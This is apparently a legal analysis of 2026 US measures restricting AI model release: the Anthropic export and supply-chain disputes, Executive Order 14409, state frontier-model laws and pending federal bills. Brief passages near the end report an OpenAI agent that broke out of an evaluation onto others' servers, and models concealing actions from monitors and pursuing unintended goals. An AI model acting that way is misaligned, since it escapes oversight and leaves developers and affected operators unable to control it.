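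It is therefore uncertain whether Americans could claim a violation of their own First Amendment rights. The government would first cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York had closed an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, since the state was enforcing a rule about conduct that had nothing to do with books. Commerce could argue that its rule about foreign hackers was also unrelated to speech, and that it affected American users only through Anthropic's own decision. Americans also had many other chatbots to use.

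The user would cite *Smith v. California*, in which the Court held Los Angeles responsible for the public's loss of access to lawful books, even though booksellers would have withheld them out of caution. Fear of penalties similarly led Anthropic to withhold access it could lawfully have provided. The withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* would also help, though it carries little weight, because it held that export limits still burden Americans who want to speak.

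If a court did apply the First Amendment, the government would have difficulty defending the order's procedure. Lutnick required official permission in advance, set no standard for granting it and no end date, and acted under a statute that closes off ordinary judicial review. The Supreme Court found roughly the same defects in Maryland's film censorship system in *Freedman*. The exemption from ordinary review makes an export order hard to challenge as an administrative decision, but it also makes the order easier to attack as a licensing requirement for speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, the user would also argue that a better filter solved the problem in less than three weeks. The government would reply that Anthropic built the filter only because of the order, which may be true.

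Foreigners living in the United States had a more direct claim than citizens because the order explicitly covered them, so their loss of access did not depend on a private decision. The Supreme Court has accepted since *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that freedom of speech protects foreigners who live in the country, while those abroad generally cannot rely on it. A German doctoral student in Boston could therefore have argued that the government had barred her from a source of information solely because of her nationality. She would have had to persuade the court that she has a right to receive a chatbot's answers as information, and that the danger from the GRU did not justify treating her as a suspect.

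The letter of 26 June gave American users their best evidence that the government was restricting their own access. In it, Commerce approved a list of American organisations for Mythos 5, although an American company needs no export licence for its American staff. Officials could say that the list mattered only for those organisations' foreign employees. But *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos models before the order. The list included little more than half that number. An unlisted American security company had to wait, while a foreign engineer at a listed company could use the model. A judge could fairly have concluded that the government was choosing which Americans could use it.

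## Pressure without a formal ban in the United States, 2026

The June order against Anthropic was a formal legal act, so a customer could challenge it in court. Officials can also get a company to hold back a model by asking, if the company fears the consequences of refusing. American courts have treated some such requests as censorship since 1963.

### Advice and threats

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which told distributors which books and magazines it considered unfit for readers under 18. The commission could not ban a book or fine anybody. Its notices thanked distributors in advance for cooperating, but reminded them that the commission had a duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions and that the police had its lists. The wholesaler for most of the state, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. A police officer usually visited soon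 afterwards to ask what the firm had done, and the firm stopped selling the listed titles and returned its unsold copies.

Four paperback publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. Justice William Brennan answered that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officials. He found the scheme was in effect a prior restraint, because it suppressed books that no judge had found obscene and gave the publishers no notice, no hearing and no clear standard. Brennan said a police officer may still advise a distributor informally about what the law requires, provided the officer really means to help the distributor obey it.

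The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she told them that Lloyd's had broken state insurance law, but that she would be less interested in pursuing the violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to stop.

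All nine justices held that the NRA had a valid claim if these allegations were true. Vullo could criticise the NRA harshly and enforce insurance law against Lloyd's, but she could not use her enforcement power to make Lloyd's punish the NRA for its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the wording of the message, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences, with no single factor being decisive. The NRA still won no damages, because in 2025 an appeals court held that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable.

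### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first big test of government pressure on an AI company began with a contract for Anthropic's Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were only written terms, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the models.

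On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th.

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

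Hegseth's post affected private access to Claude far more than the rest of the dispute did. Taken literally, it barred a company selling boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

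Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he signed two letters under two different statutes, which is why the dispute went to two courts.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Rita F. Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, heard the broader case. She provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling five months later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic won all but one of its claims, though some claims failed against agencies that had done little or nothing.

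Anthropic's main claim was retaliation. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Government lawyers argued that the dispute was about a contract term and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been arguing in public about how far the government should use powerful AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation. She cited *Vullo* for the point that officials who attack a company's business relationships may still be suppressing speech.

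The government's lawyers also argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government's own filings claimed to fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, a risk that signing the contract would not have removed. Anthropic had also worked under similar restrictions for two years and had received a top-secret clearance during that time. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until newspapers covered the dispute. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance". The memo behind the designation, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

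The order of events is weaker evidence against the government than Lin suggests. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused his terms, so the contract dispute was plainly one cause. But the dispute cannot explain the scale of the response, and fear of a sabotaged military system does not justify forbidding a boot supplier to use a chatbot.

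Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or customer, weighing its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this approach did not apply because Hegseth had gone far beyond deciding what to buy, and that the government would have lost even if it did. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

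Anthropic also won its due process claim. The government had called it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work, without first telling it why or letting it reply. The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards, but Lin found no emergency that would excuse the delay. A reply might well have mattered, because Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

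The designation rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about purchases for national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it. The government argued that Anthropic's public hostility made sabotage more likely and that judges should defer to military predictions. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert attacks and did not see how openly insisting on a contract term would lead to one. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the secretary if a supplier became an adversary by asking awkward questions.

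Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He was required to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters discussed none. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence instead of Michael. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin also found the designation arbitrary, because the official reasons looked like a pretext. Michael finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later stopped relying on the fear that Anthropic would shut Claude down mid-operation and argued instead that a future version might be poisoned. For related reasons, Lin held that nine agencies, including the Pentagon,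 lacked legal authority for their orders to stop using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as President Truman had when he seized the steel mills. Under Supreme Court precedent, a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute, and Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. So although Anthropic won the case, Lin's ruling does little to help a company challenge a presidential order solely on the ground that the president lacked authority.

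### The D.C. Circuit's opposite result

Hegseth's second letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across federal purchasing and sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April three judges refused to suspend the supply-chain risk designation while the case continued. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers, according to the order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

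On 25 September the same panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The 2018 definition covers sabotage and malicious functions, but it ends with the words "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that a person can manipulate a system without a bad motive, simply by controlling how it works, so Anthropic's usage limits met the definition. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with deceptive, hostile acts, and that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk for being willing to enforce its own contract.

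CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts. But the two courts' readings of the statutes are easier to reconcile than their results, because the word "adversary", on which much of Lin's reasoning depended, appears in § 3252 but not in the 2018 definition.

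The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Katsas concluded that Hegseth had complied with both the Constitution and the statute, while Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure, which did not include the ban on all business with Anthropic, and gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment on national security.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since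 2018. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

Neither court questioned the government's freedom to choose its suppliers. Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply not buy the product (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a poor reason to tell its other suppliers what software they may use.

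Lin's ruling also does not settle whether a model's weights or answers are speech. Anthropic won because of what Amodei and the company said about Claude, and a company that had kept silent would have had a much weaker retaliation claim.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Trump signed an order on testing powerful models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold.

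Officials also had to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. If so, it could give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing the model "to other trusted partners". The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

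The 30 days therefore fall before the first outside release, which may come well before the public one. The order does not limit how long a model may stay with trusted partners, so a developer could give officials the 30 days, restrict the model to a few chosen companies for several more months, and still be within the framework.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This limits what officials can claim to do under the order, and a court would probably quote it against an agency that treated the 30 days as compulsory. But the clause covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the president.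 Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue merely because an official had ignored section 3(c).

### Review in practice

The White House agreed the testing programme with AI companies in August. The president's instructions for designing it are public, but the government has not published the framework that the companies accepted. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, has sued for records.

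OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to some customers before others. A staggered release does not by itself show government pressure. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations before the June order, and a developer may sensibly want defenders to find software flaws before attackers get the same tool. The legal question is whether OpenAI would have opened the model to everyone sooner without pressure from officials. The answer would depend more on private messages and meetings than on the published order.

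In early December 2026 the scheme was still formally voluntary. It was less voluntary for Anthropic than for anyone else, because the Commerce Department could restore the June restrictions if the company broke its promise to agree on release procedures with the government.

### When a voluntary scheme becomes a prior restraint

The resemblance to Rhode Island's commission is fairly close. The commission had no power to ban books, and the executive order gives nobody power to ban models, but in both cases officials had other powers they could use to seriously harm anyone who refused. Silverstein knew that the attorney general could prosecute, and AI companies know that the Commerce Department can send a private letter and shut off a product the same evening, because it did so in June.

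A challenger would do well on two of the four *Vullo* questions, the government's power and its mention of consequences. The July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's export control chief, would be especially useful because he connected cooperation before release with the department's ability to limit a model's spread. The wording of the executive order favours the government. It is uncertain how companies understood the request. Some may have joined gladly because government testers know about classified attacks that company staff do not, and because taking part might protect a company from blame if something went wrong later.

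The government would also say that warning a company about lawful enforcement is not coercion. Brennan accepted that officials may explain the law to people they might otherwise prosecute. This argument is stronger if the Commerce Department has the power it threatens to use. The dispute over the June order showed that the department's power over ordinary use of a hosted model is doubtful, so a threat to use that power looks less like legal advice.

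A coerced delay is a prior restraint only if the material is speech, which would be easier to show for a chatbot's answers than for a model's weights. The challenger would not have to prove that officials disliked a particular opinion, because *Bantam Books* concerned a system for holding back material before a judge had ruled on it. *Vullo* fits less well, since a reviewer worried about hacking is not trying to punish anyone's views.

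If a court got that far, the framework's informality would count against it. The 30-day limit is short and fixed, which is an improvement on Maryland's film censorship system. But the order does not require officials to approve or refuse a release, give reasons, or go to court. The threshold is classified. In theory, a developer may release its model after 30 days even if reviewers have concerns, but it would not know whether a letter would follow.

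The government would reply that a month's delay is a modest burden compared with the harm from a wave of AI-assisted attacks, and that the delay gives software makers time to fix flaws first. That argument might persuade a judge to uphold a public, compulsory scheme with a deadline and a right of appeal. It is weaker for a scheme with unpublished rules, because a judge could not tell whether officials had asked for a month's delay or a much longer one.

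### Who could sue

Developers have the clearest claim but also the most to lose by suing. In June Anthropic negotiated instead. A developer that refused to join the scheme, criticised it publicly and then received a licence letter could bring a retaliation claim like the one Lin accepted. The claim would be weaker if the developer had refused without comment, because declining to hand over a model for testing is not obviously speech.

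The commission in *Bantam Books* threatened Silverstein, but the publishers could sue because Silverstein gave in and stopped distributing their books. A software company kept off the list of trusted partners might similarly sue over losing access to a model that its competitors could use. Its argument would be strongest if officials had helped choose the list.

Ordinary users would find it much harder to challenge such pressure in court because of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had no standing to seek an injunction, noting that the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had often acted before officials contacted them. Each plaintiff had to link a particular restriction to pressure from a particular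 official and show that this was likely to happen again.

A user who sued over getting GPT-5.6 later than a trusted partner would also need evidence that a named official had pressed OpenAI, that OpenAI delayed the release because of that pressure, and that another delay was likely. OpenAI could defeat the claim by testifying that it would have staggered the release anyway, and it would have a strong incentive to say so.

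The records suit could therefore produce the missing evidence of government pressure, such as emails in which officials asked for a delay or reminded a company of the June order. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified information and confidential business information that companies supplied, so the test results will probably stay secret. The government would have weaker grounds for withholding its own unclassified requests to companies.

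A 30-day delay would also end long before any court ruled on it, and the government would argue that the dispute had ended too. Federal courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur between the same parties. A developer that releases a new model every few months could probably use that exception. A user who had waited once would have to show that they were likely to face another delay.

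## Licensing laws and bills: how a court would test them, 2024 to 2026

The testing scheme that the White House agreed with AI companies in August 2026 has no statutory basis. Its threshold is classified, and officials are not required to give a decision. A legislature could fix all three problems. State legislatures started earlier than Congress, but the laws they have enacted let developers decide whether to release a model.

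### State laws on frontier models

California came closest to controlling release when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths. Before training began, the developer also had to be able to shut the model down completely.

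Developers cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, so a strict shutdown duty would have amounted to a ban on open-weight models. Legislators limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes the same problem in later proposals, which often assume that one company builds a product, distributes it and can control what happens afterwards. Open-source developers in California pointed out this mismatch to lawmakers and won changes.

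Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people would use them. Developers would not have needed official approval to release a model, so the bill was not a licensing law, but the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop a release. Salib and his co-authors defended limits on dangerous weights in Lawfare, but the bill's phrase "unreasonable risk" would have been easier to challenge as vague. Juries apply similar standards in negligence cases, but courts demand more precision when a law limits speech, and developers had no agreed way to measure the risk.

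Three states have since enacted laws on the largest developers, and none of them forbids a release because the model is dangerous:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a register of large developers. The text that the legislature passed in 2025 did forbid releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed that ban.
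- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

A company that released a model in California without the required report would break the law, but it could fix the violation by publishing the report, however dangerous the model was. Disclosure laws can also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requirements to disclose test results and incident reports should be easier to defend than requirements to disclose a company's opinion about catastrophic risk, because test results and incident reports are more factual.

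Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, instead limits the state's power to restrict computing. The state can restrict people's private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In effect, a Montana ban on running an open-weight model at home (test case C) would face strict scrutiny whether or not a model is speech. The Act does not bind the federal government, and because it is an ordinary statute, a later Montana legislature could pass a ban that overrides it. If the state made it a crime to run a model, it might also argue that the Act no longer protected running it because that use was not "lawful". A court would probably reject that argument, because it would leave the Act with almost no effect.

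### Preemption, interstate commerce and the xAI suits

States face limits that Congress does not. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. The order could not cancel any state law, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The task force must therefore base its suits on a conflict with existing federal law or the Constitution.

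Developers could challenge a state law under the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from it that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. A developer can't publish weights on the open internet everywhere except California, so a California ban would in practice also keep people in Ohio from downloading them. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. It rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its main practical effect is to control business elsewhere. A state that treated local and outside developers alike would have a fair chance of defending its law, and a better one if the law covered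 only hosted access, which a provider can block by location.

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued two states. Its California suit challenges AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI was unlikely to win, partly because it had not identified specific trade secrets that the summary would reveal.

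The other suit concerns Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department intervened after the December order. Colorado's law governs how businesses use AI, so even a complete victory for xAI would offer little guidance on a limit on release. The California ruling is more useful, because a developer fighting a licensing scheme would also have to specify exactly what it stood to lose.

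### Age checks

States have more freedom when they restrict children's access. Texas requires websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state may require proof of age because children have no right to see this material, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, though Justice Elena Kagan thought the law might well have survived it.

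Under *Paxton*, a state could probably require age checks for a chatbot built for sexual role play. Age checks for every general chatbot would be harder to defend, because children have a right to most of what such a chatbot writes, including homework help and violent stories, and adults would have to identify themselves to ask about history. *Paxton* also would not support identity checks on adults who want a model with hacking skills, because Thomas's reasoning depends on some visitors having no right to see the material.

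### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

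The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, with revenue above $50 million, would have to file a statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee before developing or releasing such a model. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement would give only the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, and officials could not reject it based on what the model can do.

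Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes control. Releasing a model includes letting others copy it, so the Secretary could stop a developer from publishing weights (test case A) as well as from offering hosted access (test case B). An order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its answers. It would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was not working with the developer.

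An order would go through two stages:

1. A provisional order can follow a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it on new findings.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order and gets a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary appoints the hearing officer, and must hand over the information behind the order and show "adequate evidence" for it. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard.

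Under this bill, no judge could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day might still wait about five weeks before it could challenge the facts in court. The controls on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, so the whole June dispute could have ended before a judge examined the jailbreak. A developer could also argue that a particular order suppressed its speech. That claim does not clearly fit the exception, but judges would probably read the exception broadly enough to include it.

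Even so, Anthropic would have been better off. It would have had the evidence, a written statement of what to fix and an end date for the order. Whether it would have won is less clear. The bill excludes risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's main evidence was that eight other models could do the same thing, so it would have had to rely on a different part of the definition, which counts help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available".

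The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used another statute for that purpose would be acting against Congress's express will, where his power is weakest under Justice Jackson's analysis in the steel case. A future secretary could try to avoid the clause by giving the reason Lutnick gave for the June order, the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and denying that catastrophic risk played any part. A developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

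Section 9 would stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and from requiring any approval before release. The word "new" makes it unclear whether the three existing state laws would survive. The section also does not clearly cover a ban like the one in SB 1047 if it were enforced only after a violation and required no approval or paperwork. The sponsors want one national standard, so they presumably did not intend that gap. States could still regulate users and protect children, including through age checks.

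LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large providers of hosted models to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the provider to take any of those steps, in proportion to the incident.

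This bill's trigger is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's in that something must already have happened outside structured testing. A demonstrated jailbreak would not be enough, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. But the trigger is also broader, because some of the listed incidents have no minimum level of harm. They include a model concealing an action from a monitoring system and a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which models already do in small ways. For those incidents, the requirement of proportion would be the main limit on the Secretary.

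Lieu has cited the summer's rogue-agent hacks as a reason to pass the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the bill's exclusion for testing might cover the OpenAI agent that broke out of an evaluation. The Secretary's best answer would be that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has reached someone else's servers is no longer in one.

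The bill's procedure is much harsher than the FRONTIER Act's. A provider has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The provider may then go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order. Fines run up to $20 million a day. A provider that could link the order to its users' right to receive speech would have a strong procedural argument, because the bill does not require the Secretary to give it the reasons for the order. The government would reply that stopping an out-of-control machine has nothing to do with speech, and on such facts it would probably be right.

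The bill covers open-weight developers only if they also sell hosted access. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that any test for open weights should come before publication, since nobody can switch them off afterwards. A licence is therefore the natural tool for open-weight models, but it is also the tool courts distrust most.

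### One model licence, tested

Suppose Congress passed a law with these terms:

- A developer needs a licence to publish the weights of a model, or to offer hosted access to it, if the model can break into a defended company network without human help in a government test.
- The Commerce Department must test the model and decide within 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead.
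- A refusal must give written reasons and say what change would lead to approval.
- The developer may appeal to a federal court, which must rule within 30 days.

If a licensing law covers some speech, Mark and Scher would treat it as an administrative prior restraint that could survive with the right procedural safeguards, whether it applies to open weights or hosted access. The web page for a retitled version, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the analysis a starting point, so it is better evidence of the issues than of how a court would rule.

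The licence meets most of the *Freedman* safeguards. The deadline is short, and the lack of a decision favours the developer, whereas under the Kill Switch bill it favours the government. The difficulty is the appeal, because *Freedman* required the film censor to go to court and prove its case, while this licence leaves the developer to sue.

That defect matters only if the law is content-based. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large events in city parks, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit does not need the *Freedman* procedure, although officials must still have adequate standards and applicants must be able to go to court. The government would argue that a hacking test resembles a limit on crowd size, while the developer would argue that it sorts models by what they can write. Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring the department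 to file suit within a few days of any refusal and carry the burden of proof.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that kind of caution. He thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Mark and Scher try to predict how a court will classify weights. Vagle's advice does not depend on that prediction, so it seems the better guide for a legislator. Unneeded safeguards would take some lawyers' time on a few refusals, but if weights are speech and the safeguards are missing, the government loses the whole scheme, as it did in *Bernstein*. The main drawback is that officials would have to show a judge their test results, which they could do in a closed hearing.

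**Vagueness.** The Constitution's due process clauses require a law to be clear enough that people can tell what it forbids and officials cannot enforce it as they please. A published test is much clearer than "unreasonable risk", but the law would have to fix in advance the tools and instructions testers give the model, because these affect the results. Officials could keep the individual test tasks secret so that nobody trains a model to pass or fail them, but a secret threshold like the one under Executive Order 14409 would be a serious weakness in a compulsory scheme. A developer whose model was far above the threshold would struggle to claim vagueness in any case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness claim because the law clearly covered what the plaintiffs wanted to do.

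Due process also requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes away liberty or property. A licence the developer already holds is property, so revoking it would normally require notice and a hearing. An applicant's claim to a first licence is weaker if officials have discretion to refuse. Here the law promises a licence to any model below the threshold, which gives the applicant an interest to protect. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

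Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest in speed. The stakes are high on both sides, so the risk of a mistake would probably decide the outcome. Written reasons and a chance to dispute the test would reduce that risk with little burden. Maldonado suggests borrowing from software security, where people who find a flaw report it to the company in confidence and give it a fixed time to make repairs. She would also make the government show that the same ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models. This model licence lacks that requirement, and adding it would also help the law under intermediate scrutiny.

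The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A developer refused a licence to release a model would probably lose a takings claim, even if it had spent a billion dollars on training. Under *Penn Central* (1978), courts look at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The developer would keep the weights, and could use them internally and train a weaker version for release. In *Lucas* (1992), a case about beachfront land, the Supreme Court remarked that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might even make it worthless. A developer whose model was already on sale when Congress passed the law would have a better claim, because it invested without knowing it would need a licence.

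Testing also creates a risk of takings claims over trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. It owed nothing for data that Monsanto had submitted knowing officials might disclose it. Congress should therefore specify in advance who may see a model's weights and what they may do with them. A developer that won a takings claim would receive compensation but not a licence.

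### Who would decide

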